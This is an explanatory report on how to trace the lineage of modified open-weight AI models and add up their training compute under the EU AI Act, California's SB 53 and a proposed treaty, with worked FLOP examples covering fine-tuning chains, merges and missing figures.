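# Tracking the lineage of open AI models so that the compute of successive modifications can be added up

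## How open models are modified and why anyone would add up the compute

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and change. Many people and companies train a downloaded model further, compress it or blend it with another, then upload the result, which others may modify again. Some AI rules, in force or proposed, attach duties to a model according to how much computation went into training it, and the European Union's AI Act refers to the cumulative amount. A company that trains a model from start to finish can look up that figure in its own records. When several unconnected developers have modified a model, someone can calculate the total only by working out the model's lineage (the record of which model came from which) and how much computation each step took.

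### Weights, training and the ways of changing a model

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for using them to predict the next piece of text. Pretraining sets the weights. The developer starts from random numbers, runs billions or trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) through the model, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. An open-weight release publishes the finished weights, often without the training data. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) note in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that developers are less likely to have oversight of, or control over, what others do to an open model.

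Full fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset and lets all the weights change. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that pretraining and fine-tuning use the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects. So there is no sharp line between a very long fine-tune and continued pretraining, which is further training on a large body of text, for instance to teach the model a new language.

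Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to add to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, LoRA might train one table of 4,096 by 8 and another of 8 by 4,096, then add their product to the original. This means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. People can share the correction as a separate file, called an adapter, which is useless without the model it modifies, or they can merge it into the weights and upload a complete model.

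Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. It usually involves no training. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one model, in the simplest case by averaging corresponding weights. This normally works only when the models share an architecture and, in practice, an ancestor.

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student can differ from the teacher in size and design, and it need not receive any of the teacher's weights.

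Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, has names for most of these operations. According to *Model Cards*, the site's documentation for the description files that accompany models, an uploader can label a model as a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized version or a merge of other models, but not as a distillation.

### FLOP and the 6PD estimate

The unit for training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip.) Nobody counts the operations one by one. The usual estimate for a language model is

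C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. The six comes from the way training works. When a token passes forward through the model, each weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, costs about twice as much, which makes four more.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) estimate the training compute of dense models, which use every parameter for every token, as 6 × parameters × training tokens. For example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The token count includes repeats, so the Commission enters 10 trillion for another model whose developer ran 61 billion tokens through it 164 times. The Commission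 uses compute because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data into one number that a developer can estimate fairly easily, but it concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do.

The formula also applies to modifications. A fine-tune normally leaves P unchanged, so the ratio of its compute to that of the original training is the ratio of their tokens. To use a third as much compute on the 3.8-billion-parameter model as its developer did, a modifier would have to train it on about 1.1 trillion tokens. For quantization and plain merging, D is zero or close to it. LoRA saves less compute than the small size of its adapters suggests, because every token still passes forward and backward through the whole model. It skips only the adjustments to the frozen weights, which lowers the multiplier from six to about four.

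An ordinary fine-tune uses very little compute on this scale. For the experiments in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), the researchers fine-tuned small models with three passes over 10,000 question-and-answer examples, which held fewer than two million tokens. Most of the runs took between 1.3 and 3.7 hours on one graphics card with 6 GB of memory. On a model with a billion parameters, the same three passes would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The Commission estimates that pretraining a model of that size typically takes 10²³ FLOP, about three million times as much. Yet the fine-tuning changed nearly every weight in the models' main layers, leaving at most about one in 100,000 at its old value. The number of changed weights therefore doesn't indicate how much compute the change took.

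### A family of five models

A small family of models might start with a developer who pretrains a root model, R, and releases its weights. Four other people then build on it, none of whom know one another or the developer. The first fine-tunes R to get A, and the second continues pretraining R to get B. The third merges A and B into M, and the fourth trains a student model, S, on text generated by M.

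| Model | Made from | How | What it takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | nothing earlier | pretraining from random weights | nothing |
| A | R | fine-tuning on a small dataset | R's weights, adjusted |
| B | R | continued pretraining on a large body of text | R's weights, adjusted |
| M | A and B | merging | a blend of both sets of weights |
| S | M | distillation, starting from fresh weights | M's outputs, as training data |

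A lineage graph shows this family as a diagram, with a point for each model and an arrow from each parent to each model derived from it. R is the parent, or base model, of A and B, and A, B and M are derivatives of R. The modification compute of B is the compute its maker used for the continued pretraining. Its cumulative compute is that amount plus all the compute R's developer used on R. Cumulative compute is harder to calculate for M, because two routes lead back from it to R. It is harder still for S, which shares no weights with the other models but would not exist in the same form without them.

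Real families look like this but are larger. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the declared relations among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One family begins with a Granite model from IBM and has 146 derivatives over five generations. The IBM model has eighteen children, of which five are fine-tunes and thirteen are quantized copies that added almost no compute. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had children of their own. Laufer and his co-authors also found that a family without merges is a tree, with one parent per model, a structure that a single merge like M breaks by giving a model more than one parent.

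### Why a regulator would want a running total

A rule that applies to each training effort separately gives people a reason to divide the effort up. Pistillo and Villalobos describe the simplest case, in which a developer has a model trained with somewhat less compute than a regulatory threshold and wants a stronger one. Training the stronger model from scratch would cross the threshold, so the developer trains the existing model further on general-purpose data. Each of the two training efforts uses less compute than the threshold, but their total exceeds it.

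Their example has one developer, who knows both figures. With open weights, modifications can add up without anyone planning it. Suppose four people in succession each train the model further, using a quarter of the compute that went into the root. If the duties begin at a third of the root's compute, none of the four has any, and a regulator would hear about none of their work, even though the last model has twice the root's compute behind it. This is why Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it passes 15% of the original compute "in one instance or in the aggregate".

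Ordinary fine-tunes hardly ever add up to a third of the original training compute. Williams and colleagues cite research finding that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of that compute. At 1% each, it would take 34 successive fine-tunes to pass a third, and the Granite family, at five generations, would have added about 5% along its longest line. The Commission writes that few modifications may currently meet its criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". A running total matters for modifications that use a lot of compute, such as the one that produced B, and for a future in which they are more common.

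Exempting light modifications from tracking is hard to reconcile with a rule about their combined compute. No one can tell whether a chain of fine-tunes has passed 15% without a record of the steps that individually fell short of it. Pistillo and Villalobos, however, regard fine-tuning in general as too widespread for regulators to track. At the end of 2024 they counted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face.

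A more serious objection is that the total may measure the wrong thing. Williams and colleagues report a study by Davidson and others of improvements made after pretraining that take little compute, such as fine-tuning, teaching a model to use tools, and better prompting. Most of them raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards with very little compute. Both kinds of change would add almost nothing to a running total. The total can also overstate a model's capability. If four people train a model in turn on four unrelated specialities, the sum is large, but the last model may be no more capable in general than the first. So the total is at best a signal that a model deserves a closer look. A compute threshold for a model that one company trains in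 one go has the same weakness, though the compute used is at least easy to find out.

A running total could also help limit self-improvement. A model can write solutions to programming problems, a test can pick out the ones that work, and an operator can fine-tune the model on those and begin again with the improved version. Each round is a modest fine-tune, so no round would reach a ceiling on single training runs, however many rounds there were. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that caps the scale of training, partly because they fear a feedback loop in which AI systems carry out AI research. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey that compares eight proposals for international agreements, lists a separate ceiling in this plan for post-training compute (compute used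 after pretraining), set at a tenth of the general one. Such a ceiling restrains a loop only if the compute from all the rounds is added together, and on an open model a different person could run each round. Even a perfect count could fail to restrain the loop if fine-tuning became much more efficient, because dangerous progress might then fit under any ceiling chosen today. Scher and his co-authors warn that a new method of this kind would pose a major risk to the agreement.

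### What an enforceable total requires

To enforce a rule on cumulative compute, a regulator who comes across M would need to know which parent models it came from, how much compute each step used, and who is responsible for the total.

Parentage leaves the most traces. The description file on Hugging Face has a field for the base model, which accepts several names for a merge, so M's maker can list its parents there. But the weights are the same whether the entry is correct, wrong or missing. If it is wrong or missing, someone has to recover the parents from the weights. This may be possible for A, B and M, which contain altered copies of R's weights, but S contains no such copies.

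Compute is harder to determine from outside. Anyone can read the P in 6PD off a published model, but not the D, because the file for B has the same size and layout whether its maker trained on a billion tokens or a trillion. Unless the maker discloses D, or a cloud company has a record of the hardware, an outsider has to infer it from indirect signs.

Someone also has to be responsible for the total, and the law doesn't fully settle who. Under the AI Act, the main duties fall on a model's provider, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that people who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they use more than a third of the original compute, and that most fine-tuning does not make someone a provider. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a note by the law firm Orrick, says that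 neither the Act nor the guidelines settle which party must make sure that a model still complies after a smaller modification. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) links this problem to a more basic uncertainty about how much change turns a modified model into a new one. It cites a proposal by Hacker and Holweg to judge modifications by their kind and extent, under which jailbreaking, for example, would count as substantial however little compute it took.

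In the family above, R's developer may not know that M exists. M's maker may have used no training compute, only two downloads and a few minutes on a laptop, but M has more training behind it than R, A or B. Requiring M's maker to report the total would make a hobbyist account for strangers' training runs, and requiring R's developer to report it would mean monitoring everyone who ever downloaded the file.

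## What existing and proposed rules count

The EU's AI Act counts training compute cumulatively. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act classifies a model with such capabilities as having "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the cumulative total includes computation for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation (using a model to write training material) and fine-tuning.

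This wording suits a company that trains and tunes a model before releasing it, but it suits open models less well because other people start fine-tuning after the root model's release. One answer is to treat each derivative as a new model with its own deployment. Recital 97 accepts that people may modify or fine-tune models "into new models", but as the European Commission notes, the Act does not specify when a modifier becomes the new model's provider.

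The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are meant to fill that gap. The Commission alone enforces this part of the Act and intends to base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

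The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI appear to be current, although one law firm's update would suggest that they have been reissued. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two dates for guidelines on general-purpose AI, 28 April 2026 and 18 July 2026. The Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), is dated 18 July 2025 and lists no amended version. Its overview page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, announces no new text. The firm's July date matches the day and month of the original publication, so the year is probably a mistake. The EU did amend the Act itself in July 2026, but the changes that Mayer Brown lists do not change the compute thresholds.

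### Two meanings of "training compute"

An annex to the guidelines defines "training compute" in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model", which means the passes that changed its weights. For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model has systemic risk, it is the cumulative amount, which as a general rule should include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. A provider who generates 100 samples of synthetic data and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. The European Commission lets providers leave out safety testing, experiments that only informed the researchers, auxiliary models such as those that score answers during training, and the training of a teacher model used for distillation.

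The important rule for open models is that a new model's cumulative total includes the compute used to train any existing weights that it starts from, merges or averages. This covers fine-tunes, since they start from existing weights. In the family of five models, R's training therefore counts towards A and B, and the training behind A and B counts towards M.

The Commission states this rule only for the cumulative figure. Below 10²⁵ FLOP the narrower definition applies, and it is unclear whether updates made by R's developer count as updates "in the model" when the model is B. If they don't, B's training compute is the continued pretraining alone. The Commission is inconsistent about which definition it uses. In an FAQ on its AI Act Service Desk, it describes the 10²³ FLOP threshold for general-purpose models in terms of cumulative compute, although under the annex the narrower definition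 seems to apply.

### The one-third criterion

The total compute determines how heavy the duties attached to a model are, but a separate test determines whether a modifier has any of them. The European Commission regards a modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

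The Commission chose a ratio because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on ten billion extra tokens takes ten times as much compute on a model with ten times the parameters, so a fixed limit would impose duties on people who modify large models for work that carries none on small ones. The Commission set the ratio at a third because it expects a modification of that size to change the model enough to matter to authorities and to businesses that build on it, and to involve enough new data to raise copyright questions. It also argues that the original provider of a systemic-risk model could not reasonably foresee how so large a modification would change the risks. It offers no measurements to show that these effects occur at a third rather than at a tenth or a half.

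A modifier who exceeds the compute threshold on a model without systemic risk has duties only for the modification. They must document the changes and have a copyright policy and a public summary for the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification.

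Providers may estimate both compute figures in the ratio from the model's size and token count or from hardware records, and the Commission accepts errors of up to 30%. Since each figure can be off by that much, a reported ratio of one third could mean a true ratio anywhere from about 18% to 62%.

If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of a legal threshold. The limit is then a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) otherwise. These are normally the lowest limits that the ordinary criterion could produce, because a model usually enters either class by exceeding the corresponding threshold. Modifiers who don't know the original's compute therefore usually face a stricter limit. For example, a modifier who knows that an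 open model was trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP can use up to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP without becoming a provider, while one who has no way of finding this out can use about a sixtieth of that.

This gives modifiers a good reason to look for the figure, but the Act doesn't oblige the makers of many open models to supply it. Providers must normally keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. According to the European Commission, this documentation covers computational resources. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. The exemption removes a duty to record compute for the models that outsiders are most likely to modify. To qualify, providers must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage, but not its training compute or the number of training tokens. They must still publish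 a summary of the training content, which may help others estimate the compute.

### Whose modifications, and a third of what?

The European Commission counts a model's life as starting with its large pretraining run and treats everything the provider later does to it, before or after release, as work on the same model, even if that work doubles the compute. The provider must track the total compute throughout and notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that the model will reach it. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, points out that the one-third criterion never applies to the original provider.

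The European Commission defends this in its Service Desk FAQ on grounds of legal certainty. Companies constantly adjust released models and market some of the results under new names, and the Commission finds it hard to draw a good line between significant and insignificant changes. It also concedes that telling whether a release is a new model may require technical details that are not public.

The Commission writes that "different considerations apply" to modifications by anyone else and refers the reader to the one-third criterion, which compares one modification with one original model. The guidelines contain no instruction to add up the work of successive, unconnected modifiers, and they do not specify which ancestor is the "original model" when a model has several.

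If someone trains B further, the "original model" could mean either B, the parent, or R, the root. If it means the parent, and B's compute includes what B inherited from R, the allowance grows with every generation, so each modifier may use slightly more compute than the one before. If it means the root, the allowance stays the same for every generation, but each modifier would still compare only their own compute with it.

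A bracketed example in the Commission's guidelines suggests another reading. It describes a modifier who cannot know the original model's compute because "the provider of the original model" has not communicated it. Someone who makes a light fine-tune is not a provider, so the original model may be the nearest ancestor whose maker is a provider. For most open models, that would be the root. But one bracketed example is weak evidence for this reading, and the reading wouldn't settle whether the light fine-tunes in between count towards anything.

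The gap matters most near 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a root model is trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and two unrelated developers in turn train it further with 10²⁴ FLOP each. Under the Commission's rule on existing weights, the last model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it is presumed to have high-impact capabilities under Article 51(2). But each developer used far less than a third of the compute of any model that could count as the original, so by the indicative criterion neither becomes a new provider.

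Orrick takes the silence on smaller modifications to imply that the original provider stays responsible for compliance, even for changes it did not make. The firm adds that the Act's transparency aims suffer if no one updates the documentation after such a change. This reading is plausible for a closed model, because the provider can usually see who is fine-tuning it. For the root model above, two strangers could push a company into the Act's heaviest duties without its knowledge, which the Commission probably does not intend.

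### What the draft would have done

An earlier draft of the guidelines had a test for almost exactly this case. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, released the draft for consultation on 22 April 2025 in *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*. Under the draft, someone who modified a model without systemic risk would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk if the original's cumulative compute and the modification's compute together exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. The test applied only if the modifier knew the original's cumulative compute or could "reasonably be expected to know" it.

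This was because a provider who stays below the threshold has no duty to assess systemic risk, so if a modification then takes the total above it, nobody has examined the model for such risks. In the example of the two strangers, the second would have had to assess the whole model from scratch, not only the part they had changed, using whatever information about the original was available.

The draft also counted the training behind inherited weights, so the test could have worked along a chain, with each modifier adding their own compute to the parent's total. The test's weakness was the condition about knowledge. If one person in the chain published no figure, later modifiers could say they couldn't be expected to know the total, which would have given them good reason not to ask. The July guidelines reverse that incentive by setting a lower threshold for modifiers who don't know the figure,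 but only for the one-third criterion. They have no equivalent of the cumulative test.

| | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that indicates a general-purpose model | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP |
| Modifier becomes provider of a general-purpose model | above about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | above a third of the original's compute |
| Modifier of a systemic-risk model takes on its duties | above about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | above a third of the original's compute |
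| Modifier takes an ordinary model past 10²⁵ FLOP in total | becomes provider of a systemic-risk model, if the original's compute is known or knowable | no separate test |
| Provider's own later training | a distinct model if it uses more than a third of the relevant threshold | always the same model |

Part of the last test remains. A modifier whose compute exceeds a third of an ordinary model's becomes that model's provider, and if the total is then above 10²⁵ FLOP, Article 51(2) presumably applies directly. The Commission dropped the duty on people who take a model over that threshold with a smaller addition. A cumulative rule for open models most needs to reach these people, because many different people add compute to such models.

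The draft's other limits had the practical advantage of being fixed numbers, which modifiers could compare with their own compute without knowing anything about the model's ancestors. The ratio in the final text is fairer between large and small models, but it makes each modifier's duties depend on a figure that someone else holds.

### California and a draft treaty

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good outputs) or other material modifications that "the developer applies" to a preceding foundation model. A company therefore can't treat a large round of later training as a separate project. But the quoted phrase covers only one developer's modifications. Even if the count includes the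 root model's original training, it leaves out modifications that other developers made in between, which is much the same gap as in the Commission's guidelines.

The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets a separate ceiling on post-training compute, at a tenth of its general ceiling. Because this ceiling is an amount of compute rather than a share of the root model's, an inspector could apply it without knowing how much compute was used to train the root model. The inspector would still need to know which rounds of post-training belong to the same lineage.

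### Should strangers' compute count at all?

These choices of wording reflect a disagreement in principle about what to count. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, takes the widest view. He would count all the computation causally upstream of a model, so that its total includes the totals of the models that went into it, and so on back. The argument for this is that a company can't lower the total by dividing up the work. The upstream computation stays the same if the company splits a training run between subsidiaries, releases a half-trained model and resumes training later, or trains on another model's outputs.

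A recursive count needs records that open models mostly lack. Even with perfect records, every descendant of a large root would inherit the root's entire total. A quantized copy made in an afternoon would be credited with as much compute as the model it copies. If the root is above a threshold, so are all its descendants, and the threshold loses its main benefit, which is to pick out a few models that deserve attention. Regulators would need a second test to tell which descendants matter. The EU combines a total that includes inherited compute with such a test, the one-third criterion, but applies the test to each modification separately.

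In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose excluding the compute that went into models and data that a developer obtained for free. Within a single project, they count more than the Commission does, including computation that a developer repeats to save memory, because they expect companies to exploit narrow definitions. They give two reasons for the exemption. The first is that records of where open models and data came from are often inconsistent, which better records would fix. The second, which would still apply, is that an open model already gives everybody the same capabilities without effort, so a regulator should look at what a developer adds.

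On its own, the exemption would let a company release a partly developed model, download it again and start counting from zero. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators may want to count open resources that the same developer released recently, for instance in the six months before work on the new model began. They also define a developer to include companies in a formal partnership, so that partners cannot avoid the count by passing a model back and forth through open releases. Enforcing this requires some knowledge of lineage, because a regulator has to know who released the parent model and when. The proposal does not cover successive modifications by people who have no agreement with one another.

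The best objection to the exemption is that it lets uncounted compute accumulate. When someone uploads a modified model, the next person can build on it and start their own count at zero, so the total training behind a chain of models can keep growing while each person's count covers only one step. The exemption also makes the count a worse measure of capability, which the threshold is meant to approximate. A little training on a very strong open model can produce something more dangerous than a lot of training on a weak one.

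Casper and colleagues partly accept this. They acknowledge that modest further development can substantially alter a highly capable model, and they mention SB 1047, a California bill that would have set a secondary threshold for further development of a model it already covered. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. They make no recommendation about such cases, but they do propose that developers submit itemised accounts of how each activity relied on open resources. Those accounts could put a model's parents on record even though the parents' compute added nothing to the total, and a regulator who later wanted a cumulative count could start from them.

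Pistillo and Villalobos take a middle position. They would count fine-tuning only once its compute exceeds 15% of the original model's, whether in one modification or several added together, because exempting all fine-tuning would encourage developers to shift their training into it. Their threshold is less than half the Commission's, and it also covers chains of modifications, which the guidelines don't address.

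An aggregate limit requires records of steps too small to count alone, and it also makes it hard to decide who is responsible when the total exceeds the limit. If earlier modifiers have together used 14.5% of the root model's compute, someone who adds another 1% with an ordinary fine-tune takes the chain past the limit, even though the same fine-tune applied directly to the root would have carried no duties. Making that person responsible for the whole chain seems unfair, and it would give people a reason to conceal a model's parents or to build on models with short histories. If that person is not responsible, the rule needs someone else who is, but the earlier modifiers were each within the limit when they published their work.

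## Adding up compute on a branching family of models

How quickly successive modifications add up depends on the size of each step, as the family of five models shows once it has numbers.

Suppose R has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6PD estimate, the training took 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Fine-tuning R on 100 million tokens then produced A, and continuing R's pretraining on 1 trillion tokens produced B. Merging A and B without any training produced M. The table omits the student model S, whose total depends on how a rule treats distillation.

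| Model | Tokens in this step | Compute of this step (FLOP) | Share of R's compute | Cumulative compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 100% | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| A | 100 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0007% | just over 7.2 × 10²³ |
| B | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² | 6.7% | 7.68 × 10²³ |
| M | none | none | none | 7.68 × 10²³ |

Real fine-tunes can be as small as A. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that the makers of a 405-billion-parameter model used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP to tune it to prefer better answers, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in its original training. The Commission asks providers to give compute to two significant figures when they notify it of a model. At that precision, A's total is the same as R's, and it would take about a thousand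 fine-tunes like A to change the second digit.

### Chains of modifications

A third of R's compute is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Reaching it with fine-tunes the size of A would take a chain of 50,000 people, each building on the previous person's model, which will not happen. With steps the size of B, the chain reaches exactly a third at the fifth step and exceeds it at the sixth. The six modifiers use 2.88 × 10²³ FLOP in total, or 40% of R's compute, although each used only about 6.7%. Including R's own compute, the last model took about 1.01 × 10²⁴ FLOP to produce.

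This happens only if the steps follow one another. If six people each download R and continue its pretraining separately, they also use 40% of R's compute between them, but each of their models has the same total as B. The compute people use on a whole family is therefore a different quantity from the cumulative compute of any model in it.

Pistillo and Villalobos give a reason to think that adding up small steps is meaningful. They derive their 15% limit from a scaling law, a formula for how a language model's prediction error falls as training compute grows. In the law they use, the error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Since the error varies by about 1% by chance, they look for a 2% improvement, which takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original compute, or 14.4% more. They expect this improvement whether the extra compute is added all at once or in several steps.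 By the same formula, one step like B lowers the error by about 1%, which is hard to distinguish from chance variation, and six lower it by about 5%. The chain's added compute would pass the 15% limit at the third step.

The weak point of adding up compute across successive modifications is that a scaling law describes training on a consistent mix of data, whereas training on one specialised dataset after another can overwrite what a model learned earlier.

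Steps as large as B do occur, mainly in continued pretraining and reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning for Meta's largest Llama 3 model took only about 1% of its pretraining compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on training after pretraining, or a quarter of what pretraining used. If two unconnected developers each added a quarter of an open model's original compute, together they would add half, though neither would have passed a third individually.

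Some modifications are much larger. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) covers Composer 2, which the coding-tool company Cursor built on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. A Cursor employee put the base model's share of the pretraining at roughly a quarter. If he meant compute, Cursor added about three times what had gone into the base, which is nine times the one-third criterion. *Model Drop* (2026), from the newsletter handyai, puts Cursor's own share at 85% of the total for the successor, Composer 2.5. The cumulative compute of such a modification still includes the base, even though the modification is clearly large without a running total. Cursor did not at first name the base of Composer 2, which became known only after Kimi employees examined the model. Until then, anyone who counted only Cursor's training would have missed about a quarter of the total.

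Orrick advises companies that modify models to keep track of their own changes, in case a series of small ones adds up to a new model. A company that took all six steps itself would notice the total this way, but if six unrelated developers took one step each, none of them would.

### Merges and double counting

On a chain, each modifier can get the correct total by adding their own compute to the parent's total. Adding both parents' totals at a merge can overcount, because it counts each training run once for every route from that run to the final model. Two routes lead from R to M, so this method counts R's pretraining twice and gives 7.2 × 10²³ + 7.68 × 10²³ ≈ 1.49 × 10²⁴ FLOP for M, nearly twice the correct figure.

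The error grows quickly when people merge models that are themselves merges. Suppose one person merges A and B in equal parts and another merges them 70 to 30. Each result has a naive total of 1.49 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If two more people merge those two models, again in different proportions, each result has a naive total of 2.98 × 10²⁴. A third round gives 5.95 × 10²⁴ and a fourth 1.19 × 10²⁵, which is above the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Nobody has trained anything since B, so the compute behind the last model is still 7.68 × 10²³ FLOP.

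To avoid this, the total has to run over training events instead of parents:

T(m) = sum of c(e) over all e in U(m)

Here U(m) is the set of distinct training events that led to model m, including its own training if it had any, and c(e) is the compute used in event e. A set contains each member only once, so R's pretraining appears once in U(M) however many routes lead back to it. The three events in U(M) are R's pretraining, A's fine-tuning and B's continued pretraining. Together they used 7.68 × 10²³ FLOP.

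The recursive count in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) comes close to this definition. He gives no example of a merge, where anyone tracing the computation backwards would have to notice that two branches lead to the same training run. Erben and colleagues do cover merges, and would count a shared base model once, then add the compute unique to each branch. Their study doesn't represent the Commission's views, and the Commission's rule on merged weights doesn't mention shared ancestors, but counting R twice would be hard to defend as a measure of computation "used".

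### Why published totals are not enough

If the makers of A and B publish only their totals, M's maker cannot calculate M's total, which is the sum of the two minus any compute they share. Without information about shared ancestors, M's maker can say only that the total lies between the larger parent's figure, 7.68 × 10²³, and the sum of both, 1.49 × 10²⁴.

Knowing the root isn't always enough either. If someone fine-tunes B and someone else merges the result with B, the merged model's two parents share B's continued pretraining as well as R's pretraining. A developer may also publish checkpoints, copies of the weights saved partway through training. A model made from R's checkpoint at 10 trillion tokens inherits 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, but averaging that checkpoint with the finished R adds nothing to R's total, which already includes that compute. A usable record would therefore list each stretch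 of training separately, with an identifier that stays the same in every descendant's record.

Erben and colleagues recommend a simpler rule for models that reuse existing weights as a starting point, for instance as parts of a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of several parallel sub-networks. The rule counts only the largest total of any constituent. A mixture built from ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each would then have a total of 10²⁵ FLOP, not 10²⁶. They argue that such a combination draws on capabilities its parts already have and doesn't necessarily create new ones. The rule is also practical because nobody needs to know which ancestors the parts share.

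Its drawback is that the total depends on how someone combines the parts. If someone averages the models of the six people who each continued R's pretraining separately, the total is R's compute plus all six additions, about 1.01 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but if the same six models are set side by side as experts, it is 7.68 × 10²³ FLOP. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that developers could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They know of no evidence that anyone does this, and suggest that regulators go back to adding the models' compute together if the practice becomes common.

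### When a figure is missing

The research group Epoch AI counts inherited compute in its dataset of notable models. According to the dataset's documentation, *Estimation*, a model's training compute includes that of any pretrained base models used as components. Fine-tuning compute has its own column. Many developers don't publish their compute, so Epoch AI also labels its figures by accuracy: "confident" ones are within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones within a factor of 30.

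Suppose B's maker publishes nothing and an outsider estimates B's compute at 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. The table gives the range for M's total for each level of accuracy in that estimate, assuming R's and A's compute are known exactly.

| Accuracy of the estimate for B | B's compute (FLOP) | Share of R's compute | M's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 3 | 1.6 × 10²² to 1.4 × 10²³ | 2% to 20% | 7.4 × 10²³ to 8.6 × 10²³ |
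| Within a factor of 10 | 4.8 × 10²¹ to 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.7% to 67% | 7.2 × 10²³ to 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Within a factor of 30 | 1.6 × 10²¹ to 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.2% to 200% | 7.2 × 10²³ to 2.2 × 10²⁴ |

An estimate within a factor of 3 is good enough to place B below a third of R, while one within a factor of 10 is not. Even the worst estimate leaves M well below 10²⁵ FLOP, so a missing figure may not matter if the threshold is far away. A missing figure for R matters more than one for B, because it makes the total for every model in the family uncertain. If nobody can put an upper limit on the compute of one step, the total is only a minimum, which can show that a model is above a threshold but not that it is below one.

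Published compute figures may also be wrong. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that all the jurisdictions it examines rely on self-reported compute. None has an independent technical way to verify the figures or check whether developers have disclosed all relevant training runs.

### Error margins and the EU fallback

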